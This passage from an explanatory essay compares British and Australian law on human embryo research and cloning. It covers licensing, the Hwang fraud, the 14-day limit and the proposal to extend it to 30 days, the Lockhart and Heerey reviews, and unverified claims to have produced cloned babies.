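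Many donors are IVF patients, who may find it hard to refuse a request from the clinic they depend on for a child. The clinic must therefore make someone who is not directly involved in the patient's treatment available to discuss the research, and must keep clinical and research roles separate. The HFEA can authorise payment for eggs, and in 2006 it let the Newcastle clinic offer women cheaper IVF in return for some of their eggs. The discount is effectively a payment to a woman who could not otherwise afford treatment, though unlike most research donors she was going to have her eggs collected anyway.

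Donors consent to a named project, so every project needs a link with a fertility clinic that will recruit donors for it. Only 12 clinics, about one in ten, were doing this in November 2025, when 18 projects had licences to use live human embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate that patients donated over 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019. Annual donations peaked at around 17,000 in 2004 and had fallen to 675 by 2019. The named-project rule and scientists' growing use of stem cells in place of embryos may both have contributed to the fall. Any loss of donations caused by the rule is a drawback, but under a general consent, patients would not know what they had agreed to.

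### From the first egg to the last embryo

Once the work begins, the team must label every embryo. If the HFEA requests information in writing before an inspection, the team has 28 days to answer. It must also have a written procedure to ensure that no embryo develops past the 14-day limit. If the team derives stem cells, it must put a sample of every line in the UK Stem Cell Bank, a national collection from which other scientists can obtain cells. This makes other teams less likely to destroy embryos to produce lines that already exist.

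The team may use its embryos only for the licensed project, so it cannot return even a healthy IVF embryo to a clinic for treatment. A doctor who placed a cloned embryo in a woman would also be committing a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. When the work ends, the team must destroy any remaining embryos. Under the HFEA's code of practice, it should do so with "appropriate sensitivity", in recognition of the embryo's special status.

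### Newcastle's blastocyst and Hwang's fraud

Miodrag Stojkovic and Alison Murdoch led the Newcastle team that received the 2004 licence. In May 2005 the team reported that it had cloned human embryos using eggs from eleven women, and that one embryo had reached the blastocyst stage but yielded no stem cells. The nuclei came from embryonic stem cells, which are easier to return to an embryonic state than adult cells, so the experiment did not show that scientists could clone an embryo from a patient.

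A much bigger announcement the same week drew attention away from the news. Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, had claimed in 2004 to have extracted stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Now he claimed to have made eleven stem cell lines from different patients, using only 185 eggs. If this had been true, therapeutic cloning would have been close to practical use.

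A Korean television programme raised doubts about how Hwang had obtained the human eggs he used, and then about his results. Scientists online noticed that some of his photographs were duplicates. In January 2006 a university investigation concluded that he had fabricated the data in the two papers and had no stem cells from any cloned embryo. The journal *Science* retracted both. His team had used more than 2,000 eggs, including some from junior women in his laboratory. A Korean court later convicted him of embezzlement and of breaking the country's bioethics law.

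The fraud meant that nobody had done what the Roslin team was licensed to do. It also showed why the British rules on eggs mattered, since a junior researcher can hardly refuse a request for her eggs from the head of her laboratory. But this kind of licensing would not reliably catch invented data, because inspectors check consent forms, embryo numbers and premises, and leave it to other scientists to find out whether the results are real.

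### Stem cells without embryos

Cloning returns an adult cell's nucleus to an embryonic state by exposing it to the contents of an egg. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto got much the same effect in mouse skin cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 his team and another in Wisconsin reported success with human cells. Making these cells, known as induced pluripotent stem cells, does not require eggs.

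That same month Ian Wilmut, who had led the Dolly experiment and held the Roslin licence, said he was giving up his plans to clone human embryos because he thought the new method had more promise. It used skin cells, which are much easier to get than human eggs, so even scientists with no moral objection to cloning had a practical reason to stop.

Therapeutic cloning first worked in 2013, when Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. Human eggs tend to start developing too soon during the procedure, so the team added caffeine to delay this. The nuclei came from the skin cells of a foetus and a baby. The following year, researchers succeeded with adult cells, including those of a woman with type 1 diabetes.

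Researchers still dispute whether cloned stem cells are better than reprogrammed ones. In 2014, one comparison, which involved Mitalipov's group, found that cloned cells more closely resembled stem cells from IVF embryos, while another found about as many defects in cloned cells as in reprogrammed ones. Any advantage seems too small to justify collecting the eggs that cloning requires. Cells grown from ordinary embryonic stem cells have reached clinical trials for diabetes and Parkinson's disease, but cloning has not produced a treatment, and no British team has reported stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The hopes that ministers sincerely expressed to Parliament in 2001 turned out to be wrong for this technique.

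### Hybrid embryos and edited ones

The HFEA licensed the King's College London and Newcastle teams to use animal eggs in January 2008, while Parliament was still debating the new Act. In April the Newcastle team announced that it had put human nuclei into cows' eggs and that the embryos had lived for about three days.

Under section 4A of the amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, scientists need a licence to create, keep or use such an embryo, and may not place it in a woman or an animal. The 14-day limit also applies. The section covers several other mixtures, such as a human embryo with an animal gene inserted, and any other embryo containing both human and animal DNA if the animal DNA does not predominate.

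Parliament had argued about hybrid embryos for months, but research on them produced almost nothing. Both teams said in 2009 that they had failed to get funding. An American group reported the same year that animal eggs did not switch on the human genes that an embryo needs, which suggests that the approach would have failed even with more money.

The HFEA made its most productive decision of this kind in February 2016, when it allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of donated IVF embryos with CRISPR. The work did not involve cloning. The team disabled a gene called *OCT4* in 41 embryos and stopped the experiment after seven days. In 2017 it reported that embryos without a working copy of the gene usually failed to form a proper blastocyst. The team could not have learned this from mice alone, because the gene seems to matter somewhat later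 in mice. Because the law banned placing an altered embryo in a woman, the research could start without anyone first having to decide whether edited children were acceptable.

### Why 14 days

The Warnock committee recommended a 14-day limit partly because the primitive streak appears at around that time. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is not yet settled how many individuals it will become. The committee also considered when an embryo might begin to feel pain, which cannot happen before it has a nervous system. The limit was a compromise, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes in a companion briefing on the ethics of the limit (2025) that the committee did not think an embryo suddenly acquired moral status on the fourteenth day.

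The evidence was compatible with limits other than 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, around when the nervous system starts to form, while the British Medical Association favoured 14. An American government advisory board had also chosen 14 days in 1979. Warnock later defended a fixed number by arguing that everyone can count to 14. A limit based on sentience or moral status would have left scientists and inspectors arguing over each embryo.

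The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day, so a scientist cannot continue past then even if the embryo is abnormal or developing slowly and has no streak. The first day is included, so if work on a clone begins on 1 March, it must stop by the end of 14 March. Any time the embryo spends in a freezer is not counted.

### When scientists reached the limit

In 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days. The 14-day rule did not stop any experiments until 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for almost 14 days. The embryos organised themselves without any maternal tissue, though not entirely normally. Most scientists had assumed that an embryo would need contact with the womb to do this after the first week.

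The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop on the limit soon afterwards. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, participants saw large potential benefits in growing embryos for longer, but no particular reason to expect rapid progress. Jonathan Montgomery, the council's former chair, thought Parliament was unlikely to change the law without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case".

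Scientists have since tried to supply one. In the third week, in a process called gastrulation, the embryo turns from a simple sheet of cells into three layers, from which all the organs develop. Mistakes in this process may cause miscarriages and birth defects. Researchers can sometimes get tissue from terminated pregnancies, but rarely from before about day 28. *Human embryo research*, an article by the London law firm Bristows, describes the gap between days 14 and 28 as a "black box". It also reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the Dutch limit to 28 days.

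In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research also stopped advising an absolute ban on embryo research beyond 14 days and proposed that regulators consider projects case by case. The HFEA discussed extending the limit in November 2024, found evidence of support and recommended 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

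It was still unclear how much scientists could do with the extra time. When the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviewed the published research in 2025, it found no reports of human embryos grown past day 14, even from countries that might allow it. Scientists had grown monkey embryos for about 27 days, but not reliably. Human embryos implant differently, so the same methods might not work for them. Some critics therefore thought it was too early to change the law, especially as research on the second week had only just begun.

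Embryo models grown from stem cells are not a full substitute for an extension, because scientists can only tell whether a model is accurate by comparing it with real embryos, and they have little to compare it with for the third and fourth weeks. Models may reduce the number of embryos that researchers need, but the council thought they were unlikely ever to replace embryos completely.

### The proposal for 30 days

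On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended raising the limit to 30 days. It described its review as the most extensive since Parliament set the limit. An expert working group considered the science, ethics, regulation and views from abroad, and commissioned a public dialogue. The dialogue included a "citizens' summit" of about 110 people broadly representative of the UK population, and discussions with groups that medical researchers often overlook.

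The council chose 30 days so that scientists could study how the first organs form and how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. If the tube doesn't close properly, the child may have spina bifida. The tube normally closes by about the end of the fourth week, so a 28-day limit might force researchers to stop just as the process finished. The council hopes the research will lead to fewer miscarriages, more successful IVF and a better understanding of developmental conditions.

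Thirty days would be the maximum, and a team that wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a particular stopping point for its project. If the HFEA agreed, it would write that limit into the licence and monitor the work. A team studying gastrulation might have to stop at day 20, for example, even if another team could continue to day 30. The council says the safeguards reflect what people in the public dialogue wanted: a clear limit in law, research that can be expected to benefit the public, and strong oversight.

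This seems a sensible arrangement if one accepts the case for going past 14 days. But that case requires giving up one of Warnock's reasons, because an embryo at day 30 can no longer split into twins and is plainly one individual. The concern about pain gives more support to the new limit, because the nerve connections needed to feel it form much later. People who think an embryo's moral status grows gradually can also accept 30 days if they expect more from the research in return. People who think that status begins at fertilisation would consider research at day 1 and day 30 equally wrong in principle.

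### Whether the limit ever limited anything

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, criticised the proposal the day it appeared. Her comments are in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), a collection of responses for journalists. She pointed out that the 14-day limit hardly restricted anybody when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists began asking for an extension once it seemed they might be able to exceed it. She wondered whether the limit had ever been a moral constraint, or only a symbol to reassure the public that some things were off limits.

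Smajdor also questioned the evidence of public support. Participants in the dialogue were moved by the benefits of longer research, but they had learned of those benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from a change. She added that earlier campaigners' promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now looked exaggerated.

Norah Fogarty of King's College London, first author on the *OCT4* study, defended the review in the same collection. She agreed that the limit was an ethical question for society, not a scientific one. But she said the public wanted research into miscarriage, stillbirth and congenital conditions, and that scientists could not do it properly without studying the stages at which these problems arise. She thought 110 people was a normal size for an exercise of this kind. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Crick also welcomed the proposal, provided the research had robust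 review and oversight.

Smajdor is right about the history, but the limit still had practical effects. It helped persuade Parliament to allow embryo research in 1990, and it gave scientists a clear place to stop when they reached it in 2016. Since then, British researchers have had to destroy embryos that they might have been able to keep alive. A limit set before the technology exists can therefore still bind people later. It is not yet clear whether Britain will keep such a limit once it gets in the way of research that many people want.

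The same problem could easily recur. Nobody has grown a human embryo to day 30, so the new ceiling would also restrict very little at first, and scientists may ask for more time when they approach it. The limits on individual projects would partly address this, since a team with permission to reach day 20 would be restricted much sooner. But the HFEA could relax those limits without going back to Parliament, as long as it stayed below 30 days.

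Her complaint about the promises is harder to answer, and therapeutic cloning supports it. Hopes of matched tissue for patients helped win the vote on the 2001 Regulations, but none came from cloning. Embryo research did, however, improve IVF and lead to embryo testing and mitochondrial donation. Fogarty and Lovell-Badge had both reviewed a draft of one of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2025 briefings. It is normal to ask specialists to check the science, but some of those praising the review had also helped with it. In its other briefing that year, the council asked how likely the benefits were and whether live embryos were the only way to get them. Parliament should want specific answers to both questions before it votes.

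### What would have to change

The council can only advise. The 14-day limit is in the Act itself, and neither the HFEA nor a minister can extend it. Ministers can make regulations that forbid keeping or using embryos in further circumstances, but loosening the rules would take a new Act of Parliament.

The government is not known to have responded to the 30-day proposal, and ministers have still not introduced a bill on the HFEA's 2023 proposals. A bill to extend the limit would also let members propose amendments to any other part of the Act, including the permission to clone embryos. This may be one reason no government has hurried to introduce one.

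## Australia banned both kinds of cloning, then allowed one

In December 2002 the Australian Parliament made it a crime to create a cloned human embryo for any purpose. Four years later it allowed scientists to create them for research under licence, but placing one in a woman remained a crime. Australia ended up with much the same policy as Britain, but did so by repealing part of a ban. The 2002 Act had also required an independent review of the ban within three years, a requirement that the British 1990 Act does not contain.

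### The ban of 2002

The Australian constitution gives the federal Parliament no general power over medical research, so in April 2002 the prime minister, John Howard, and the heads of the state and territory governments agreed to pass matching laws. Howard's government introduced a single bill that June, and the House of Representatives split it in two. Howard voted for the split and the Labor leader, Simon Crean, voted against it, according to *Conscience Votes in the Federal Parliament since 1996* (McKeown, Lundie and Woods, 2008).

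The cloning bill then passed both houses without a counted vote. The other bill, which let scientists use leftover IVF embryos under licence, passed its final votes by 99 to 33 in the House and 45 to 26 in the Senate. Because the original bill had been split, members could vote against embryo research and still support a ban on cloning.

The *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* set a maximum of 15 years in prison for intentionally creating a "human embryo clone", placing one in a human or an animal, or importing or exporting one. It was no defence that the clone could not have survived. Britain's emergency Act, passed a year earlier, covered only placing the embryo in a woman and set a maximum of ten years.

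A longer list of offences carried up to ten years each. They included:

- creating an embryo by any process other than fertilisation
- creating an embryo outside the body, unless the aim was a pregnancy in a particular woman
- growing an embryo outside the body for more than 14 days
- creating an embryo with genetic material from more than two people
- altering the genome of a human cell with the intention that descendants should inherit the change
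- paying for eggs, sperm or embryos, beyond reasonable expenses.

The Act defined a human embryo clone as an embryo that is "a genetic copy of another living or dead human" and did not come from the fertilisation of an egg by a sperm. Copying the genes in the nucleus is enough, and the copy need not be exact, so differences in the egg donor's mitochondrial DNA are no defence. The Act also provides that an embryo made by splitting does not count as created by fertilisation. This provision would have almost no purpose unless the other half of a split embryo counted as "another living human", though someone could still dispute whether it does. British law is unclear on splitting.

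The Australian drafters also avoided the problem that Britain's highest court had to resolve, because their definition covered embryos whose development had started with fertilisation or "by other means".

Section 25 required the minister to arrange a review by people every state had agreed to. The reviewers had to consult widely, consider advances in science and "community standards", and recommend amendments before the Act's third anniversary. Whatever they recommended, the cloning ban would stay in force unless Parliament voted to change it. The Progress Educational Trust was therefore wrong to call this a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date.

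### The Lockhart review

In June 2005 the government appointed a committee of six, chaired by John Lockhart, a retired federal judge. Its other members were a Nobel laureate in medicine, a neuroscientist, a neurologist, a clinical ethicist and a lawyer who also worked on ethics (Beran 2005, *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning*). Unlike the Warnock committee, it had no theologian.

The committee published a discussion paper, held meetings in every state capital and visited two research centres. Stobbs (2006), in *Lockhart Review into human cloning and research involving human embryos*, reported that it received 1,035 written submissions and heard 109 people in person. More than 900 of the submissions came from private individuals. Even opponents of stem cell research agreed that the review was wide-ranging, according to *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian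 context* (2008).

On 19 December 2005 the committee delivered 54 recommendations. It wanted reproductive cloning to remain a crime, but wanted the law to permit nuclear transfer under licence for research, training and clinical uses, provided that nobody placed the embryos in a woman or grew them for more than 14 days.

The members had decided early on not to apply any single ethical theory, because Australians disagreed about which one was right. Instead they used a rule, quoted in the Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning* (2011), that the more good an activity might do, the stronger and more widely shared the objections must be before the law forbids it. A total ban may be justified if nobody has established the benefits, or if objections are widespread and deeply held. The rule clearly supports banning reproductive cloning,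 which almost everyone opposed and few people had any use for. It favours licensing research cloning, because that might help many patients and the public was divided about it.

The rule is a sensible way to make law for people who disagree, but it depends heavily on estimates of benefits that do not exist yet. The Lockhart committee worked while Hwang Woo-suk's claims to have made stem cells from cloned embryos still looked genuine. Stobbs notes that the Australian Stem Cell Centre, the main research body in the field, cited those claims in its submission. Investigators in Seoul were exposing the fraud just as the committee delivered its report.

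The committee also wanted Australia to remain a leader in medical research. The Stem Cell Centre's chief executive, Hugh Niall, told Beran that the ban put Australian scientists on an "unequal footing" with those in Britain. But the committee advised against letting scientists create embryos by fertilisation for research, which British scientists could do with a licence. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* therefore goes too far when it complains that the review turned an ethical debate into a technical one and valued scientific knowledge above everything else.

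Parliament did not adopt two of the bolder recommendations. One would have let scientists put human nuclei into animal eggs, reducing the need for eggs from women. The other would have let the licensing committee interpret the Acts and license research that the Acts did not expressly permit but that fell within their general tenor. Niall called this "an insurance policy" against an unexpected breakthrough. British ministers can extend the legal definition of an embryo with the UK Parliament's approval, but the Australian proposal would have given the regulator wider discretion.

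### From a cabinet refusal to a conscience vote

In June 2006 the cabinet rejected the committee's advice on cloning. According to the Progress Educational Trust, Nick Minchin, the government's leader in the Senate, gave these reasons: Parliament had clearly opposed cloning only four years earlier, Hwang's results were fraudulent, and nobody had yet made stem cells matched to a patient. These were good reasons for caution, though the lack of matched stem cells was also to be expected, since scientists had barely been allowed to try the technique.

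Howard was still defending the cabinet's position in early August. Just over a week later, McKeown and colleagues recount, he faced a revolt among his backbenchers and allowed a conscience vote, in which members need not follow their party. Kay Patterson, who had been health minister when Parliament passed the 2002 ban, introduced a bill to allow cloning for research while keeping the ban on reproductive cloning.

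The Senate passed the bill on 7 November 2006 by 34 votes to 32, with ten senators absent, according to McDonald (2006), in *Stem cells*. A tied vote fails in the Senate, so one supporter changing sides would have defeated the bill. The House of Representatives voted for it on 6 December by 82 to 62, then rejected an amendment by 76 to 53 (*Votes and Proceedings*, 2006). Howard and the new Labor leader, Kevin Rudd, both voted against the bill, although most of their own members in the House voted for it.

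What the public wanted is unclear. In *Australia's House of Representatives approves cloning bill*, the Progress Educational Trust cited a poll in which 80 per cent supported therapeutic cloning research. But in a 2005 survey that the Legislation Review Committee later quoted, 58 per cent thought cloning would make their way of life worse and 19 per cent thought it would improve it. People probably answered differently depending on whether the question mentioned medical research.

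The state parliaments then had to decide whether to change their own laws. In New South Wales, the Catholic archbishop of Sydney, George Pell, warned Catholic politicians that voting for the change would have consequences for their place in the church, but the lower house passed the bill by 65 votes to 26. Western Australia's parliament refused to allow research cloning, so the national system that the governments had agreed on in 2002 was no longer fully uniform.

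### What became lawful and what stayed a crime

The amending Act of 2006 took effect on 12 June 2007. It added "for Reproduction" to the title of the 2002 Act. Scientists could now create embryos by nuclear transfer, or any other process that does not involve fertilisation, if they had a licence from a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). The NHMRC is the federal body that funds medical research and advises the government on health.

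No licence can authorise growing an embryo for more than 14 days, not counting time in a freezer. Placing a clone in a human or an animal, or importing or exporting one, is still a crime with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Parliament raised the maximum to 15 years for most of the other acts that no licence can authorise, including exceeding the 14-day limit and making heritable changes to the genome. It lowered the maximum for creating a clone without a licence from 15 years to ten.

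Australia, unlike Britain, still bans scientists from creating embryos for research by fertilising eggs, although they may now create them by cloning. With a licence, they can fertilise an egg and study it until just before it first divides, when it becomes an embryo under the Act. People who think an embryo matters because of what it is will find the distinction between cloning and fertilisation odd, since the resulting embryos are so similar. It makes more sense to people who worry about treating ordinary human conception as a way to produce laboratory material.

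Australia's law on egg donors is also stricter. A clinic may repay a woman's expenses but may not offer her any "inducement, discount or priority" in return for eggs. The maximum sentence for offering one is 15 years. The HFEA let a Newcastle clinic offer egg donors a discount on IVF, which would have been a crime in Australia.

According to The New Atlantis, the bill passed only because opponents won a last-minute amendment against human-animal hybrids. The Act does seem to have changed late, because it still contains a note that a licence can cover putting a human nucleus into an animal egg, which the section on licences does not permit. That section allows only one kind of hybrid, in which a fertility clinic tests sperm on an animal egg and stops before the egg divides.

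### Thirteen licences and a second review

An applicant must satisfy an ethics committee before the licensing committee can approve the project. Everyone whose egg or body cell the scientists use must consent. The licensing committee must also consider how likely the work is to produce a significant advance that scientists could not reasonably achieve any other way.

Sydney IVF, a fertility company, got the first Australian licence to clone human embryos in September 2008. By 2011 the licensing committee had issued 13 licences of all kinds, most of them for work on leftover IVF embryos. Three of the 13 covered essentially one project, probably the cloning at Sydney IVF. The company could use only eggs unsuitable for fertility treatment, and supporters blamed these "substandard" eggs for the lack of results. The Legislation Review Committee was not convinced, because foreign teams with better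 eggs had not succeeded either. No Australian team has reported stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

The 2006 Act required another review, with a report due before 12 December 2010, but the minister announced the reviewers only nine days after that deadline. Peter Heerey, another retired federal judge, chaired the new committee of five, which included a Catholic priest, Kevin McGovern, and Loane Skene, who had been Lockhart's deputy. It reported in May 2011 with 33 recommendations. It favoured keeping the law's basic structure, and most of the changes it proposed would have strengthened the licensing committee's powers.

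All five members wanted to keep the ban on reproductive cloning, and none of the 264 submissions had asked them to lift it. A majority wanted to continue licensing cloning for research, but said that, after so little progress, the licensing committee should be harder to persuade that a new cloning project would lead to a significant advance.

McGovern dissented, using Lockhart's own rule. He argued that in 2006 cloning had seemed the only way to get stem cells matched to a patient, but scientists could now make such cells from skin. The benefits of cloning were therefore mostly theoretical, he said, while many people still objected strongly to creating embryos in order to destroy them. He wondered whether his colleagues were giving the ethical concerns more than "lip-service". Another member, the midwife and ethicist Faye Thompson, shared his concerns but accepted the majority's recommendation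 because of the tougher test for licences.

McGovern had the better argument under the rule as Lockhart stated it. The majority replied that nobody could predict where the research would lead, which is true of almost any research and would rarely justify a ban. They argued more convincingly that a demanding licensing committee could reject weak projects without a change in the law.

The majority's evidence about public opinion was weaker. They suggested that the fall in submissions, from 1,035 to 264, might mean that people increasingly accepted embryo research. But people might also have stopped expecting to change anything, and 188 of the submissions opposed using embryos in research.

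### When an embryo model is an embryo

In 2006 Parliament also replaced the definition of a human embryo, closely following Lockhart's proposal. Under the new definition, an embryo can arise from the first cell division after an egg and sperm complete fertilisation. It can also arise from any other process that starts the "organised development" of an entity with a human nuclear genome, altered or not, if that entity has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears.

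Members of Parliament were thinking of cloned embryos, but the definition was later applied to embryo models too. In March 2021 a team led by Jose Polo at Monash University in Melbourne reported that it had turned adult skin cells into structures resembling blastocysts, which it called iBlastoids. The team did not consider them embryos, but the NHMRC's licensing committee later decided that they met the legal definition. Anybody who makes them in Australia therefore needs a licence and must observe the 14-day limit. The maximum penalty for making them without a licence is ten years in prison.

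The British regulator holds that today's models are not embryos. The two countries differ partly because their laws define "embryo" differently. British law relies on the word's ordinary meaning, and one reason for excluding models is that they cannot become a baby. In Australia a model needs only the potential to reach about the fifteenth day of development. That test is much easier to meet, and scientists could in principle carry it out in a dish. But someone has to make a borderline model to find out whether it passes, and if it does, they have already committed a crime unless they had a licence, so a cautious scientist would apply for one first or work on something else.

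The Nuffield Council on Bioethics blames this interpretation for effectively halting the research in Australia. A broad definition makes it harder to avoid regulation by inventing a new method, but it can also lead to heavy criminal penalties for work that Parliament never discussed.

### Mitochondrial donation

The 2006 Act banned using fertilisation to create embryos with genetic material from more than two people. Scientists could create such embryos by other means under licence, but nobody could place one in a woman. Australian patients therefore could not have mitochondrial donation. Some submissions to the second review asked for more freedom to study it, but a majority of Heerey's committee recommended no change.

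Parliament legalised the treatment in 2022, again by a conscience vote. The House passed the bill by 92 votes to 29 and the Senate by 37 to 17. People call it Maeve's Law, after Maeve Hood, a girl from Victoria with a severe mitochondrial disease. By then Britain had allowed the treatment for more than six years, and families and doctors had been campaigning for Australia to do the same.

Australian law introduces the treatment more gradually than British law. It first allows research, training and a clinical trial, each under its own kind of licence. Clinics can offer the treatment outside a trial only at a later stage, if the government makes the necessary regulations. In 2023 the government gave A$15 million to the mitoHOPE programme, led by Monash University, to run the trial. In 2025 the licensing committee gave the fertility company Monash IVF the first licence, which covers research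 and training but not treating patients. As of late 2026 there was no report of a birth from the treatment in Australia.

A trial should give Australia better evidence than it would get if several clinics each treated patients in its own way. But some women will be too old for treatment by the time it is widely available.

### Australia and Britain compared

| | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
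| Definition of an embryo | "A live human embryo", however it was made | The result of fertilisation from the first cell division, or of another process if it could reach the primitive streak stage |
| Ban on reproductive cloning | Up to 10 years for placing any embryo in a woman that is not a permitted embryo | Up to 15 years for placing a clone in a human or an animal |
| Research | Cloned, fertilised and some human-animal embryos, under licence, for up to 14 days | Cloned and leftover IVF embryos, under licence, for up to 14 days |
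| Who reviews applications | The HFEA, a separate statutory body | A committee of the NHMRC, which also funds medical research |
| Means of change | An Act of Parliament, or regulations on a few points | A federal Act, with matching state laws |
| Scheduled reviews of the law | None | Two, which reported in 2005 and 2011 |

The two regulators have different public roles. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* argues that the Australian committee is less visible than the HFEA because it is part of a larger organisation, and that it mostly administers the law. The HFEA consults the public and campaigns for changes to its own statute. Australia's scheduled reviews did some of that work, with the advantage that the reviewers were not seeking more power for themselves.

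### Whether the reviews made the law too easy to loosen

Supporters of scheduled reviews can point to what happened after the cabinet refused to change the law. Without Lockhart's report, backbenchers would have had to start from nothing. The report gave them detailed proposals that had already been through public consultation, and according to its long title, the 2006 Act is based on them. In Britain, by contrast, the HFEA proposed changes to the law in 2023 and the government has still not introduced a bill.

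For opponents of embryo research, the reviews reopened a compromise almost as soon as Parliament had made it. Some members may have accepted research on leftover IVF embryos in 2002 because all cloning was to be illegal, but four years later Parliament legalized cloning for research. Five months after the new law took effect, scientists reported that they could make stem cells from human skin, which removed much of the reason for cloning embryos. If the first review had come three years later, it might well have recommended keeping the ban.

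One review recommended changing the law to allow cloning when the research looked promising, while the other recommended keeping the law that allowed it, with stricter licensing, when the research looked much less promising. This suggests that a permission is harder to remove than a ban, though there is also a practical explanation. A regulator can refuse licences if the scientific case is weak, but it cannot grant them, however strong the case, if Parliament has banned the research.

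On balance, the reviews made the law more responsive without guaranteeing that it would be loosened. The cabinet was free to reject Lockhart's advice, the Senate came within one vote of doing so, and the second review recommended no major relaxation of the rules on cloning or mitochondrial donation. Neither review weakened the ban on reproductive cloning, which had almost no opponents. A scheduled review seems most likely to loosen the parts of a law that people already disagree about.

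Heerey's committee wanted further reviews every five years, but Parliament did not require them in the Acts. The next big change, on mitochondrial donation, came eleven years later, and no scheduled review prompted it.

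## Why no cloned child is known to exist, and why gene-edited children do

In Britain and Australia it is a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, and nobody in either country is known to have done it. This is weak evidence that the bans work, because no cloned child is known to have been born anywhere, including in places without a ban. Three gene-edited children are known to have been born, all in China, where government rules already forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Comparing the two cases helps separate the effect of the law from that of other obstacles.

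### Rules in the rest of the world

The first international ban on human cloning opened for signature in January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly. It is a protocol of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, and it prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol defines genetically identical as sharing the same nuclear genes, and it allows no exceptions. Its parent treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, prohibits deliberately changing the genome of a person's descendants. Both treaties bind only the countries that ratify them. Britain has signed neither, so its bans depend entirely on its own statutes.

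Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against it. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to cover research cloning too, which Britain would not accept. In 2003 a committee postponed the question by 80 votes to 79. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Supporters of research cloning could read this as leaving them free to decide that some cloning was compatible.

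The declaration is not a treaty, and voting for it created no legal duty, although The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes it as "ratified" by 84 countries. Australia voted for the declaration and legalised research cloning the following year.

The United States has no federal law against cloning a person. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a narrower bill against placing clones in a womb, by 213 votes to 204. In place of a ban, the country has several partial restrictions:

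- In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, wrote to research ethics boards that existing law already covered human cloning. Anyone who wanted to try it had to apply to the FDA, which would refuse on safety grounds.
- Since the mid-1990s Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Privately funded scientists may still do it.
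- When The New Atlantis counted state laws, in its 2015 report, seven states banned all human cloning and ten banned only the reproductive kind. More than half the states had no law on cloning.

One of the states without a law was Oregon, where Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team derived the first stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

### People who said they had done it

Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced in the winter of 1997–98 that he would clone a person before any government could forbid it. In an essay for the magazine *WIRED* he wrote that "Cloning is inevitable" and that if he did not do it, someone else would. He never reported making even a cloned embryo. Dave Karpf (2024), a political scientist who has studied the magazine's back issues, found the same confidence throughout its coverage of cloning. On its February 2001 cover, the magazine predicted a human clone within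 twelve months. The president of Infigen, an animal cloning company that shut down in 2003, told the magazine that somebody was surely already cloning a person because it was "too bloody easy".

Others went further than Seed and said that they had started pregnancies or delivered children:

- Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, said in 2002 that a woman was carrying a clone and would give birth in January 2003. In 2009 he told an Italian magazine that he had produced three cloned children, by then nine years old. That would mean they were born before the pregnancy he had announced in 2002.
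- Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky and at first Antinori's partner, said in 2004 that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman, who did not become pregnant. By 2009 he was claiming eleven transfers to four women, without a birth.
- Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created human life, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl called Eve had been born. A journalist who had agreed to arrange DNA tests gave up within days because Clonaid would not give his experts access to the family, and said the story might be a hoax.

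A DNA test could have settled any claim of a birth, but none of the claimants ever allowed one. A cloned child could still exist in secret, since the parents would have good reason to hide the child's origin. But Antinori and Clonaid wanted attention, and proof would have brought them far more.

### How much criminal law explains

Bans probably hindered these people. Antinori and Zavos said they would work in countries they refused to name, which cut them off from the best clinics and made it harder to hire good embryologists. Even the FDA's legally untested claim to authority had some effect. The New Atlantis reports that nothing followed from the 1998 letter, but in 2001 FDA inspectors visited Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, and the company agreed not to clone anyone in the United States.

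But criminal law cannot be the main explanation, because it had too many gaps. The scientists who first got human cloning to work in the laboratory were in Oregon, where no state law stopped them from starting a pregnancy and the main legal obstacle was the FDA's claim to jurisdiction. China, where scientists first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method, had ministry rules against cloning a person but did not make it a specific crime until 2021. If the threat of prison were all that prevented cloned children, the first ones should have been born in places like these.

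### Difficulty and danger

Until 2013 nobody had grown a cloned human embryo well enough to get stem cells from it, so the bans of the 1990s and early 2000s forbade something nobody could do. Seed and Antinori were promising births a decade or more before the best laboratories could get a cloned embryo through its first few days of development.

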